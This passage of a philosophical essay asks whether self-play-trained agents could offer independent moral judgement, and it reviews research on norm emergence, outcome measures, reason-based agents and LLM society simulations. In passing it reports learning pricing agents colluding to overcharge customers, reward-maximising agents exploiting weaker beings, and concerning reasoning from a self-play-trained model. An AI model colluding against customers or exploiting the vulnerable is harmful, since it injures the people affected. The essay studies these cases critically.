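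Anagnou and Salge include a related condition in their definition of a norm. They require that the members of a group be able to affect one another, and to reward or punish one another through something they act as if they care about. For example, farmers could have a norm about pigs, but the pigs could not help maintain it.

Self-play could produce a norm against cruelty to the animals, since punishment can stabilise almost any rule. But agents that gain nothing from the animals' welfare would have no more reason to punish cruelty than kindness.

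Human infants are better protected than pigs, because their parents can retaliate on their behalf and most of them will grow up to be players. An orphan who will die before adulthood has neither protection, although most people would think it especially wrong to mistreat such a child. Simulated agents have no parents or childhood unless the designers include these.

People can also be outside the game because others keep them out. O'Connor cites the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that the social contract of the colonial era was really an agreement among white people that excluded everyone else. Countries that professed liberal ideals did not extend them to the people they enslaved and killed. A population of agents could likewise be fair to one another while taking whatever they liked from anyone who could not fight back.

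A designer can add the missing reason. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* points out that damages grow with the harm that overcharging does, whereas fixed fines do not. If we charge each shop in our example for the £2 that each of its 50 customers overpays, its profit at the high price falls from £300 to £200, which is no more than it would earn by competing. But the designer has to decide that the customers' money matters, and that overpayment should be measured from £8 rather than £5. To protect animals in the same way, a designer would have to decide which animals count and how much of their pain outweighs an agent's gain.

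### What any social world has in common

A defender of self-play can reply that norms arise from conditions found wherever agents live together. The agents compete for scarce resources, meet repeatedly, and can hurt one another. Nobody has to invent these conditions, and they are not human preferences. On this view, agents that adapt to them learn about social life in general, and it hardly matters who built the simulation.

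Much of this is true. Skyrms proved that the stability of equal division once most players are fair does not depend on one particular learning rule. Self-interested agents also have reason to return favours wherever they meet often enough and can recognise each other. A society of intelligent aliens would very likely have some rules about who gets what, and self-play might tell us something about which rules could survive there.

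The shared conditions do much less to determine which rule a society adopts. Anagnou and Salge give the example of sharecropping, which is common partly because splitting the crop spreads the risk of a failed harvest between landowner and labourer. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil, rainfall and size of landholdings. Scarcity and risk explain why the villagers share the crop, but not how much each side gets.

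Social predators also face scarcity, repeated contact and mutual danger. D'Arms and colleagues suggested testing whether such conditions lead to equal shares by looking at how these predators divide their prey. They found no studies in a brief search, but reported that lions do not share equally, based on nature documentaries they had watched. This thin evidence counts slightly against the idea that social life naturally produces equal sharing.

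O'Connor's models raise a more serious difficulty, because inequality emerges in them whenever agents can recognise social categories, treat members of different categories differently, and learn to do what benefits them. She expects most social groups to meet these conditions. If a norm gains authority by arising from conditions that nearly every society shares, then discriminatory norms have as much authority as fair ones. A defender who accepts the fair norms and rejects the discriminatory ones must be relying on some other standard.

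Mutual vulnerability also varies enormously, although the reply treats it as fixed. Adults are much less vulnerable to infants than infants are to them, and the same is true of people and most animals. Designers have to decide how far their agents can hurt one another, just as they decide how many apples there are and how often two agents meet. Making the agents equally vulnerable leaves out the relationships in which people most need moral protection, but if designers include weaker beings, agents that maximize only their own reward will learn to exploit the weaker ones.

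David Hume thought that justice arises from conditions much like these. He accepted that if we lived among creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but they would have no claim on us in justice. Hume could appeal to humanity because he believed people naturally feel some sympathy for others. Agents trained only on their own reward have no such sympathy unless their designers put it there.

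## Values that enter when researchers read and select results

Even if designers could build a world with none of their values in it, they would still have to describe what the agents did. Most of the agents discussed so far have no language, so they cannot tell us they think hoarding is wrong. They move, eat and fire beams, and researchers decide which of these actions to call cooperation, fairness or a norm. Researchers also decide which experiments to develop and publish. Both kinds of decision can make a population look more like us than it is.

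### Naming behaviour

In the prisoner's dilemma, the designers label one action "cooperate". When agents walk around gathering food, no single action amounts to cooperating, so researchers have to decide which behaviour counts. Leibo and colleagues proposed scoring each policy on some measure of social behaviour and choosing cut-offs for cooperation and defection. In Gathering, the measure was how often an agent fired its beam. Aiming the beam is also the difficult part of that game, so a high score for defection may partly reflect ability.

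Wei and colleagues classed an agent in Cleanup as a "cleaner" if it averaged at least 50 cleaning actions in a game of 1,000 steps, and as a "free rider" otherwise. In many runs, one agent did nearly all the cleaning while the other ate nearly all the apples, which they described both as free riding and as a division of labour. We might use the first description for a flatmate who never washes up and the second for a couple who have split the housework sensibly, but we can't tell from the counts of cleaning and eating which one fits the agents.

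### Choosing a yardstick

Researchers also need a way to measure how well a whole group is doing. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) argues that no single number is adequate and proposes four measures: total reward, equality, sustainability (how late in the game agents collect their rewards), and peace (how rarely they knock one another out). *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) uses similar measures: the share of cooperators, the average resources, and, for fairness, the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality.

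These measures can produce surprising results. When Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Harvest, the selfish pair scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality, and the pair trained to value altruism and fairness scored 0.96. The selfish agents had stripped the orchard and earned about a third less than the other pair, but each earned almost the same amount. Anyone who judged by equality alone would have rated the selfish pair as fairer.

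Mohamed and colleagues showed that the choice of measure can change which setting counts as best. They tried 108 settings for groups of five agents in Cleanup and picked the best one twice, first by total reward and then by *Nash welfare*, a kind of average that falls sharply when anyone has very little. Two agents with 50 apples each have a Nash welfare of 50, while two with 100 and 0 have a Nash welfare of about 9. The setting with the highest total reward divided the reward very unevenly, and the one with the highest Nash welfare produced the agents described earlier, which shared the apples and the cleaning about equally.

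The period over which researchers measure rewards also matters. If the agents in Mohamed and colleagues' lever game took turns at the lever, their rewards would even out over time, but within any one game they would look as unequal as a group in which the same three agents always lost. The researchers could tell these groups apart because they averaged over many games. A researcher who had not thought of turn-taking might miss it. A norm that people have no name for would be even harder to notice, and unfamiliar norms are much of the reason a second opinion on ethics would be worth having.

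### Deciding that a norm has emerged

Many simulations count a behaviour as a norm once a set share of the population follows it. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, found that most of the studies they reviewed required 90%. A few required 100%, and one counted whichever behaviour was most popular. An earlier survey had found thresholds from 35% to 100%. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), which simulates how agents behave during an epidemic, also uses 90%. If 85% of a population shares its food, sharing counts as a norm under an 80% threshold but not under a 90% one.

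Morris-Martin and colleagues add that researchers rarely say how long the behaviour must last. They also question whether the word "norm" is justified when agents have only learned which action brings the highest payoff. In one study they describe, a selfish agent started sharing to increase its own payoff, and observers interpreted this as adopting a sharing norm.

### Scoring agents against human norms

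A more direct approach is to write down some moral norms and measure how well agents follow them. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem, in which an agent must either let a runaway trolley hit several people or save them by harming others. In one, the trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can flip a switch, which kills three others instead, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills only the bystander.

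The designers choose the norms and rank them. With two norms, their standard formula gives the higher-ranked one 200 times the weight of the other. Suppose the norms are to avoid harming anyone by a direct personal act, and to minimise deaths. Applying the formula to the three choices gives these scores out of 1:

| | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|
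| **Do nothing** | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| **Flip the switch** | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| **Push the bystander** | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Pushing the bystander is the worst choice under one ranking and the best under the other. Philosophers have argued for decades about which ranking is right, and the score depends on which one the designer chooses.

Rosen and colleagues trained single agents, not populations. In one group of dilemmas, an agent trained only to reach its goal scored 0.192, while an agent that also lost reward for breaking the norms scored 0.996. This result is useful to engineers who want agents to follow a given set of norms. But an agent that acted at random scored 0.955 on the same dilemmas, so a high score need not mean an agent has learned anything about morality. If a self-play population scored well, its behaviour would resemble the chosen ranking, but a low score could be the fault of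 either the agents or the ranking.

### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge offer a definition of a norm that avoids both thresholds and moral standards. A norm, they propose, is a regularity in a group's behaviour that members maintain by affecting one another's *stakes*, meaning anything an agent acts as if it cares about. It must also be one of several regularities that similar groups could have reached. They turn this into three tests:

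1. Does the behaviour become more alike across the group?
2. Does the regularity disappear if the agents can no longer affect one another's stakes?
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different outcomes?

If all the animals in a dry region drink at the only waterhole, the landscape explains their regular behaviour, and they would still drink there if none could affect the others. High-speed trading firms do affect one another, because each loses profits when a rival becomes faster. But every market of this kind ends in a race to the highest speed technology allows, so the structure of the competition fixes the outcome. By contrast, the learning agents that kept prices high count as having a norm, because their prices differed from run to run.

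A regularity can also continue after the reactions that created it stop, as when people keep up a custom that nobody enforces any more. Anagnou and Salge still count such a regularity as a norm if the group's own members once maintained it.

### Applying the tests to one population

In *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2023) simulated populations that start with 100 agents eating from a shared store of food. The agents adapt by evolution instead of reinforcement learning, but the tests work in the same way. Each agent has three numbers that start between 0 and 1: the size of its bite, the largest bite it tolerates in others, and the strength of its punishments. After eating, it checks the ten agents that ate before it and punishes any whose bite was larger than it tolerates. A punishment of strength *S* takes *S* units of energy from the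 target and 0.1*S* from the punisher. Agents that run out of energy die, and those with plenty reproduce.

Bite sizes varied widely at first, then became much more alike, and the average settled after about 200 rounds. Tolerance and punishment did not always converge, so bite size is the best candidate for a norm.

To test whether the agents' punishments keep bites small, a researcher could set the strength of all punishments to zero and let the population keep evolving. An agent that raises its bite from 0.3 to 0.4 gains 0.1 units of energy a round, but one punishment of strength 0.5 takes away five times as much. Without punishment, agents with large bites would probably have more offspring, and small bites would disappear. For a population trained by reinforcement learning, the researcher would also have to let the agents keep learning, because a fixed policy might still avoid large bites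 long after punishment ended.

Finally, the average bite settled at different sizes in different runs. If the small bites did disappear without punishment, this population would pass all three tests.

That would make the small bite a norm, but the moral vocabulary comes from the researchers. They call populations with large bites more selfish, and they call an agent a hypocrite if it punishes bites smaller than its own. When they added random noise to the agents' behaviour, many populations shrank to about 20 agents with larger bites. But 20 agents eating about one unit or less each would leave most of the 100 units of food that arrived each round, so a large bite left nobody short. Anagnou and colleagues suggest that these agents may have taken larger bites to withstand constant punishment, which sounds more like self-defence than selfishness.

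### Same outcome or different outcomes

Comparing repeated runs shows why it is hard to get moral evidence from self-play. If runs settle on different outcomes, the result is partly arbitrary. A population that settles on a bite of 0.2 is not obviously wiser than one that settles on 0.4. If every run reaches the same outcome, the set-up may have fixed it, as the market fixes the trading race, even though it may look like a discovery.

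Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Flint and colleagues in which language-model agents earned points by matching a partner's choice between two words. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. Interaction had amplified preferences the models acquired in training, so the agreement of the largest populations is not evidence that they had discovered a correct word.

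A result that appears in most runs is no easier to interpret. If 80 of 100 runs end in equal sharing, that figure still depends on the starting conditions and on which agents meet each other, as it did in the cake game.

Researchers could avoid this difficulty only by finding the same result across different set-ups. If equal sharing keeps appearing when they change the rewards, the training partners and the balance of power, none of those choices alone can explain it. They have to vary whatever might be producing the result. A thousand runs that differ only in their random seeds cannot reveal the influence of a reward that all of them share.

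A rule that every population reached would not be a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition. The definition is meant to detect norms rather than moral truths, so this is not a flaw. But passing all three tests is not a sign that agents have discovered something about ethics, since a moral discovery that every population made would fail the third test.

### Choosing which results to pursue

Agreement across set-ups is convincing only if researchers also report the set-ups that disagreed. Suppose a team looking for equal sharing tries 100 set-ups. It has time to develop only ten, so it picks ten that looked promising and tunes them further. In nine of them, the agents then share equally whenever the team reruns the set-up, and the team publishes those nine. The table compares a world in which equal sharing is common with one in which it is rare.

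| | Half of all set-ups lead to equal sharing | One in ten leads to equal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **Set-ups tried** | 100 | 100 |
| **Equal sharing at first** | 50 | 10 |
| **Set-ups tuned further** | 10 | 10 |
| **Set-ups published** | 9 | 9 |

Readers see nine successes in both worlds, so they cannot tell from the published results which world they are in. If the team had reported all 100 first attempts, the difference between 50 and 10 would have been obvious.

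Researchers who try many settings can find one that produces the behaviour they want even when that behaviour is very rare. If only one setting in 50 leads to equal sharing, and settings succeed or fail independently, a team that tries 108 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁸, or about 89%, of finding at least one. Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 settings and reported their procedure. They chose settings using three random seeds, then trained the chosen ones again from scratch on eight new seeds. This guards against mistaking a lucky run for a reliable one. It cannot correct for the choice of what to look for, because a setting that reliably produces equal sharing will pass however many others the team discarded.

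A search for the best training settings can even determine what agents are rewarded for. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents could send messages and earned extra reward when these influenced what others did. In the game Cleanup, the best setting rewarded the part of the network that chose messages only for influence, not for collecting apples.

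Researchers can select results without being dishonest. They may look harder for bugs when their agents starve one another than when the agents share, although sensible-looking results can contain bugs too. Anagnou and colleagues discovered only after publication that their program had been making mutations far more extreme than they intended, but correcting the error changed little.

### Whether every instrument needs a human standard

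A defender of self-play can reply that people need some standard to read any instrument. Doctors decided what temperature counts as a fever, but they still learn something about a patient by reading a thermometer.

This is a good defence of many of the measurements above. A utilitarian and an egalitarian who counted how often an agent cleans would get the same number. A human standard is also harmless when the question is whether a rule meets a goal that people have already chosen. For example, researchers who want to learn whether a sharing rule survives when some agents cheat can define survival before training and accept whichever answer they get.

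The standard does harm when it settles the question the agents were supposed to help answer. If we want to know whether fairness requires equal shares, but we measure fairness by how equal the shares are, no population of agents could show us that unequal shares can be fair.

The defender might suggest calibrating the agents as we do a thermometer, which we check in ice water, where we already know the temperature, and then trust elsewhere. We would keep only the populations that avoid pointless cruelty, and then consult them on questions that people dispute. Their avoidance of cruelty would no longer be evidence, since we had selected them for it, but their answers to the disputed questions might be. However, we understand why a thermometer that reads correctly in ice water should also read correctly on a patient, and we have no comparable account of why agents that avoid cruelty should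 be right about euthanasia. Many different populations could also pass the cruelty check and then disagree about euthanasia.

Human standards bias the findings most when researchers use them to decide which measures to keep. If researchers discard every measure that does not give a result that fits those standards, the remaining measures will all fit them, however the agents reason. Preregistration (committing to the measures in advance) and blind reading (judging behaviour without knowing which set-up produced it) can reduce this bias.

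## Whether the trained agents reason about right and wrong

Careful measurement might show that a population of agents has a norm of sharing, but it would not show that the agents think sharing is right, or that they think anything about sharing at all. Agents that have no opinions about ethics cannot offer a second opinion on it.

### Complying, judging and having reasons

Three drivers never park in the disabled bay outside their supermarket. Ann is afraid of the fine. Ben believes it is wrong to park there, though he has never thought about why. Cath believes it is wrong because someone who can barely walk may need the space. A researcher watching the car park would see the same behaviour from all three.

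If the supermarket stopped fining people, Ann would start using the bay, but Ben and Cath probably would not. If an ambulance crew needed to stop there, Cath could weigh that against her reason for keeping the bay clear, while Ben would have little basis for deciding what to do.

Ann avoids parking in the bay because of the fines, so her behaviour is evidence about the fines and not about whether parking there is wrong. To be a moral witness, an agent must at least judge that an act is right or wrong, as Ben does. This holds on a constructivist view too, because avoiding a penalty is not the same as agreeing to a rule.

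If the agents make no moral judgements, we could use their behaviour as evidence of what is right only in the way we use a thermometer reading as evidence of temperature, by knowing how one depends on the other. We do not know how the agents' behaviour depends on what is right. A judgement, even a mistaken one, would at least be about the question we are asking.

Cath is a more useful witness than Ben. A moral witness can't build up a winning record as a Go program can, so we would have to assess it mostly by its reasons.

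*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following Haas and colleagues, makes a similar distinction in evaluating language models, between *moral performance*, producing acceptable outputs, and *moral competence*, producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes *moral agency*, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. A witness probably doesn't need full moral agency, since a ten-year-old who says a rule is unfair may be right no matter how responsible we hold her for her conduct.

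Among the agents in earlier sections, those of Vinitsky and colleagues came closest to judging right and wrong, because they learned to predict what the group would punish. But a driver might predict where traffic wardens will be in much the same way, without judging whether it is wrong to park there. The agents could not represent the possibility that the group was punishing something harmless, which is the kind of conclusion people reach when they campaign against a law that everyone around them enforces.

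### What a reward can represent

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, by Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik, treats an agent's ordinary reward as a standard of self-interest and morality as a separate standard. By the self-interest standard, an action is good for the agent if its reward is positive, and right for the agent if it belongs to the policy that yields the most reward overall, even if the action's own reward is negative.

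They argue that the moral standard needs its own reward function because what is best for an agent can conflict with what it morally ought to do.

They also doubt that a single number can represent reasons. A run is good for your health but physically uncomfortable, and these are different kinds of consideration. If we score them +5 and −2, the agent receives a reward of 3. It would receive the same reward for a nap scored +3 with no drawbacks, so the reward does not record that the run had one.

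This matters when duties conflict. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and on the way you see a child drowning. You should save the child, but the promise still counts for something, which is why you feel you should apologise to your friend afterwards. An agent that received 100 for the rescue and lost 5 for the broken promise would receive a total of 95, which doesn't indicate that it owes anyone an apology.

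An agent's reasons also matter when we ask it to justify itself. Knoks and Slavkovik call "it maximized the reward" an uninformative answer. With suitable reward functions, it would be true both of an agent that rescued a drowning child and of one that pushed the child into the water. They distinguish getting things right from merely doing the right thing. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets things right, while someone who makes the same donation to look good merely does the right thing, even though the money does as much good.

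A second reward function would give the agent a moral standard, but whoever wrote the function would decide what that standard was. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early example by Abel and colleagues, in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. The agent gets a reward of 1 for baking if baking is ethical, 3 for killing if killing is ethical, and nothing for the wrong choice. It can also ask a companion which act is ethical before choosing. If both possibilities are equally likely, the average reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once, and 2 for asking first. The agent learns to ask, which seems sensible, but if the companion answers "killing", then killing three people is morally right by the only moral standard the agent has.

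Designers can keep considerations separate by giving the agent several reward functions. In work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, each function represents one value, and the agent satisfies the highest-ranked value first, then the next. Knoks and Slavkovik regard this as an improvement because the promise and the rescue are no longer added into one total. However, the ranking is fixed, while the importance of a consideration usually depends on the case. A child's welfare outweighs a dinner appointment when the child is drowning, but a promise to collect a friend from hospital could outweigh the same child's wish to go swimming.

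Self-play agents rewarded only for their own points therefore have no moral standard, while those given moral rewards, such as the agents Tennant and colleagues trained, have their designers' standard.

An agent trained only on reward might still reason about right and wrong, because it can have concepts that its reward function doesn't contain. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants, yet a woman who decides it would be wrong to lie to her sister isn't estimating how many grandchildren she will have. A trained network might similarly form something like the idea of a wrong act because it helped the network earn reward. I see nothing incoherent in this, but the experiments in earlier sections give no evidence that it happened, since an agent that merely predicted who would retaliate, and when, would have behaved the same way.

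### Agents that act on reasons

Another approach is to build reasons into the agent directly. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed an agent that works out its duties before it considers its reward. It has to deliver a parcel across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall in, and the agent can knock someone off the bridge by walking into them. After some training it might hold two rules:

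- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

Each rule connects a fact to a duty, and the fact is the agent's reason. The agent keeps a ranking of its rules. At each step it finds the rules that apply and checks whether one move can serve all of them. If no move can, a higher-ranked rule overrides a lower-ranked one. The agent then rules out every move that does not begin to fulfil the remaining duties, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy chooses among the moves that are left.

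The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a *moral judge*. When it violates a duty, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. Suppose it has learned to rescue people who are drowning and to wait when somebody is blocking the bridge, but not which duty ranks higher. If both situations occur at once, it picks a duty at random. If it waits, the judge replies that it should have carried out the rescue because a person was drowning, and from then on the agent ranks rescuing above waiting.

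Baum and colleagues left testing to later work. In 2025, Lisa Dargasz built a first version for her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A program with hand-written rules served as the judge. The agent learned the judge's rules and ranking, then acted on them consistently.

Dargasz compared the reason-based agent with one that had learned the same duties through rewards. In one test, a person was drowning slowly enough for the agent to wait until the bridge was clear. The reward-trained agent learned to wait and rescued everyone without pushing anybody in. The reason-based agent also rescued everyone, but it set off immediately and knocked the person on the bridge into the water every time.

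The agent without explicit reasons had therefore behaved better, at least in that world. Dargasz replies that a real rescuer would not know how long a person has left, so an agent should not learn to rely on that information. Another of her tests supports this worry. A reward-trained agent performed perfectly with the left bridge blocked, but when the right one was blocked instead, its delivery score fell from 1,000 to 477 and it often pushed people into the river.

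But the reason-based agent has a comparable weakness, because it cannot take probabilities into account. In a version of the world where a person in the water had a 30% chance of drowning at each step, the agent failed to save the person in most runs. It still put the rescue first, even though an attempt could mean pushing someone else in.

We can use this agent's rules to explain that it left the bridge because someone was drowning, which is a much better answer than "it maximized the reward". Knoks and Slavkovik point out that explaining why a drowning person is a reason to do anything takes a different kind of answer, one that draws on a moral theory about, say, welfare or dignity. The agent has no such answer. It treats drowning as a reason because the judge taught it to, and a judge with other priorities could have taught it to rank waiting above rescuing.

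The designers also decided which facts the agent could recognise as morally relevant, which duties it could have, and which moves would count as starting to fulfil them. Dargasz accepts that the quality of the agent's reasoning ultimately depends on the judge, and asks who should have that authority. She suggests involving ethicists, and warns that relying on public opinion could commit the system to ethical relativism without anyone noticing. The later design in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) keeps an outside authority in this role, called a "Moral Advisor", which could be a human overseer, a committee of experts or an existing system of norms.

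These agents can represent reasons in a way that ordinary reinforcement learners cannot, which makes them easier to inspect and correct, as their designers intended. But their moral judgments would mostly repeat the judge's, so they would add little independent evidence about right and wrong.

### Agents that could revise their values

Michele Campolo, an independent researcher, wants to build an agent whose values can come to differ from its designer's. He describes one in *Free agents*, a post from December 2023. "Free" refers to freedom of thought, so such an agent could be as restricted in its actions as a chatbot that only answers yes or no.

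The agent builds a map of the world in which each situation has a number for how desirable it is. The designer sets the first numbers, and the agent tends to move towards situations with higher ones. It can also perform *mental actions* in a private workspace, such as copying in information, altering it, or comparing it with a memory. It learns these much as it learns its other actions, and in a complicated world they are worth learning because they help it plan.

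The agent described so far reasons about how to get what it values. Campolo adds that reasoning can also change what the agent values. His examples of this in people are a philosopher who revises her values as she learns more ethics and a person who becomes an atheist and stops valuing prayer.

He illustrates the mechanism with a robot whose programmers have given it a silly rule: once it has seen yellow, it must believe that yellow is the most important colour. At first this belief does not affect what the robot does. A second mechanism then compares the robot's actions with its beliefs about value and gradually replaces habits that conflict with them. Eventually the robot chooses yellow shoes over red ones. In a free agent, learned reasoning would take the place of the silly rule.

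Campolo says he offers neither code nor a complete blueprint, so there is no agent to test. His design also needs people to choose the first values, the training environment and the mechanism that brings actions into line with beliefs. This seems acceptable if reasoning can correct a bad start, as it sometimes does in people. As one way to get moral thought started, he suggests exposing the agent to the ethical literature through something like an education. This is less acceptable for our purposes because it might well produce a thoughtful agent, but not an independent one.

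A reader commenting on *Free agents* raises the more basic difficulty that the agent needs some idea of what would count as evidence about goodness. Human philosophers usually treat their intuitions about particular cases as evidence, even if unreliable. Those intuitions come partly from human evolution and society. An agent without them needs something else to reason from.

Suppose an agent's designer has made it value its own supply of energy, and it reasons that other agents value theirs too. It could conclude that everyone's energy matters, or that each agent has reason to look after its own. Both conclusions are consistent with everything it knows. To get from valuing its own energy to concluding that everyone's matters, it needs a principle of impartiality, and whether to accept that principle is one of the things we hoped it could help us decide.

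Campolo expects that sufficiently knowledgeable reasoners would agree that suffering is bad. He could be right about agents that suffer, since being in pain might be evidence that pain is bad. But a penalty in reinforcement learning is only a negative number, and we don't know whether any artificial agent feels anything when it receives one. Campolo lists the capacity for pleasure and pain among the possible requirements for moral thinking.

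### Agents that argue in words

Language models readily produce moral judgements and reasons for them. Several models placed in a simulated society will discuss who deserves a share of the meat. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of roughly this kind, in which agents in a text-based society of hunter-gatherers gather plants, hunt, talk, share food, rob, fight and have children. Most of the experiments used GPT-5-mini.

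Each run started with eight agents, two of each moral type. *Universal* agents help everyone and harm nobody. *Reciprocal* agents help those who treat others well in return. *Kin-focused* agents help only their relatives, and *selfish* agents help nobody, including their own children. Children inherit their parents' type. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in four settings and counted how often each type still had living members at step 80.

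| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plentiful food, types visible** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Scarce food** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Less time to talk** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Types hidden** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation was the main driver of survival and that selection strongly disfavoured selfishness. The totals support this, but the numbers are small. With plentiful food, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones, and with scarce food, reciprocal agents did better than universal ones by only one run.

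According to the paper, selfish agents failed when food was scarce because they recognised one another as rivals and attacked each other first. When agents could not see each other's types, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and lost a useful partner. Universal agents didn't need to work out who deserved help, and others rarely mistook them for enemies.

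These findings concern which moral types survive. The agents did not reason their way to those types, because the researchers assigned them in the prompt, and each agent checked that its plan was faithful to its type before acting. Zhou and colleagues describe individual behaviour in the simulation as "instruction-following" and say they are interested in what happens to the population. Another model, GPT-5, correctly inferred an agent's type from its behaviour about 89% of the time, so the agents were evidently good at acting according to their assigned types.

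In a single run, the same model argues for universal kindness in one role and for robbing the neighbours in another. Even if both arguments are convincing, neither shows what moral views the model holds, if any.

Researchers could leave out the roles and ask the model for its own view, but they disagree about how much reasoning lies behind the answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 language models using a well-known scale of moral development. Most human adults argue at stage 4, which appeals to law and social order, while the models' explanations clustered at stages 5 and 6, which appeal to more abstract principles. Some models gave these higher-stage explanations for choices that belonged at a much lower stage. This suggests that, at least in those models, the explanations did not produce the choices.

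*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that earlier tests did not draw out everything the models could say. When the strongest models listed what an analysis of a moral case should cover, they included 83% to 89% of the considerations on lists written by people. This is fairly good evidence that the models can identify what people regard as morally relevant.

A model that has read a great deal of moral philosophy should be able to produce most of the considerations a philosopher would, so its ability to do so is not evidence that it reasons independently. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes judging competence by the structure of a model's judgements rather than by whether they match human answers. This would suit self-play agents better because it would not penalize them for disagreeing with humans.

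### Self-play with "zero data"

A few recent methods seem to train language models without human data. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by self-play on programming puzzles it set itself, and described the method as using "zero data".

The model alternates between two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input. A computer runs the program to get the correct output and keeps the result as a puzzle if everything works. As solver, the model sees part of the puzzle and has to supply the rest, for example by predicting the output. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts:

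- 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails
- 1 minus the solver's success rate otherwise

A puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.75. The proposer scores highest with puzzles that are hard but possible, so the puzzles have to become harder as the solver improves.

The model scored an average of 1.8 percentage points higher across coding and mathematics than models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples. Practice on programming puzzles also raised mathematics scores, by 10.9 points for one model and 15.2 for another.

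But "zero data" describes only this stage of training. Zhao and colleagues started from language models that had already learned from vast amounts of human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random settings. That text included plenty of mathematics, which is probably why practice with programs could improve the models' mathematics so quickly. Larger starting models also gained more, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from smallest to largest.

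If somebody adapted this method to ethics, the model would set itself moral dilemmas and answer them in a human language, using what it had read about promises, harm and fairness. Self-play might make its arguments more consistent, or lead it to conclusions nobody had written down, but it would still have started from our moral concepts. It would also have no equivalent of the computer that checks the answers.

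In the original experiment, a version built on the Llama 3.1 model occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning enough to call an "uh-oh moment", though nothing in the puzzles called for it. But the model had already been trained on much of the internet, which contains many examples of alarming reasoning, so we can't treat this as a view it formed by itself.

### Whether independence and judgement can go together

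No agents that have plausibly avoided human moral text have yet been shown to make moral judgements. The agents that do state moral judgements were trained on human moral writing. Such training does not seem to be necessary in principle. Our ancestors began to call things wrong without earlier moral writings to copy, and without being taught ethics by natural selection. A process that rewards something other than moral judgement can therefore produce creatures that make moral judgements.

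I think training alone doesn't disqualify an agent from being a moral judge. Evolution and our parents shaped our own judgements through something very like rewards and punishments, so if it did, it would disqualify us too. An agent's standing depends on what its training has produced. Many people who learned as children that slavery was acceptable later condemned it, using other moral ideas they had learned. An agent that could likewise use some of what it learned to reject other parts would be a serious candidate for a moral judge, wherever its abilities came from.

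It is not clear why self-play would produce independent moral reasoners. An agent rewarded only for its own points needs to predict what others will do to it, but acting on a belief that some profitable act is wrong would reduce its reward. There may be exceptions. Zhou and colleagues' universal agents earned trust quickly because they did not calculate whom to help, so an agent that sincerely held a principle might find partners more easily than one always looking for an advantage. Training might then favour something like conviction, though a reliable habit of helping might work equally well.

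We would also have to recognise a moral judgement if the agents made one. If a population that invented its own signals flashed a red light whenever a member hoarded food, the light might mean "that's wrong", but it might equally mean "I'm about to punish you" or "others here will punish you". We would have better grounds for the first reading if agents also flashed the light at acts that nobody punished, or at a custom that the whole group enforced.

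Teaching the agents English would make them much easier to understand, but it would also introduce our morality. Removing moral philosophy from the lessons would not be enough, because words such as "steal", "cheat", "cruel" and "promise" also appear in novels, court reports and board game instructions, usually in ways that convey approval or disapproval. The alternative is to leave the agents with their own language and learn it from them, as a linguist does in a community whose speech nobody has recorded. The linguist can begin with things that matter to everyone involved, such as hunger, rain and children, but we would have much less in common with agents whose world consists of berries and a punishing beam.

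## How much agreement between self-play populations would prove

Suppose that a hundred populations, trained separately and without human text, all came to forbid cruelty, and assume for now that their norms express moral judgements of some kind. How much their agreement would prove depends on what else could have produced it.

### The argument from agreement

Hazem Hasan's *Awesome Evidence for Morality* (2026) argues that agreement of roughly this kind would be evidence for moral realism. The essay answers people who are sure that objective morality doesn't exist by describing observations that ought to make them less sure. One is a distant galaxy whose stars spell out a message that Kant was right about everything. A more practical one is moral agreement between minds of very different designs, such as an AI and an octopus's mind scaled up to human intelligence. Applied to self-play, the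 argument goes like this:

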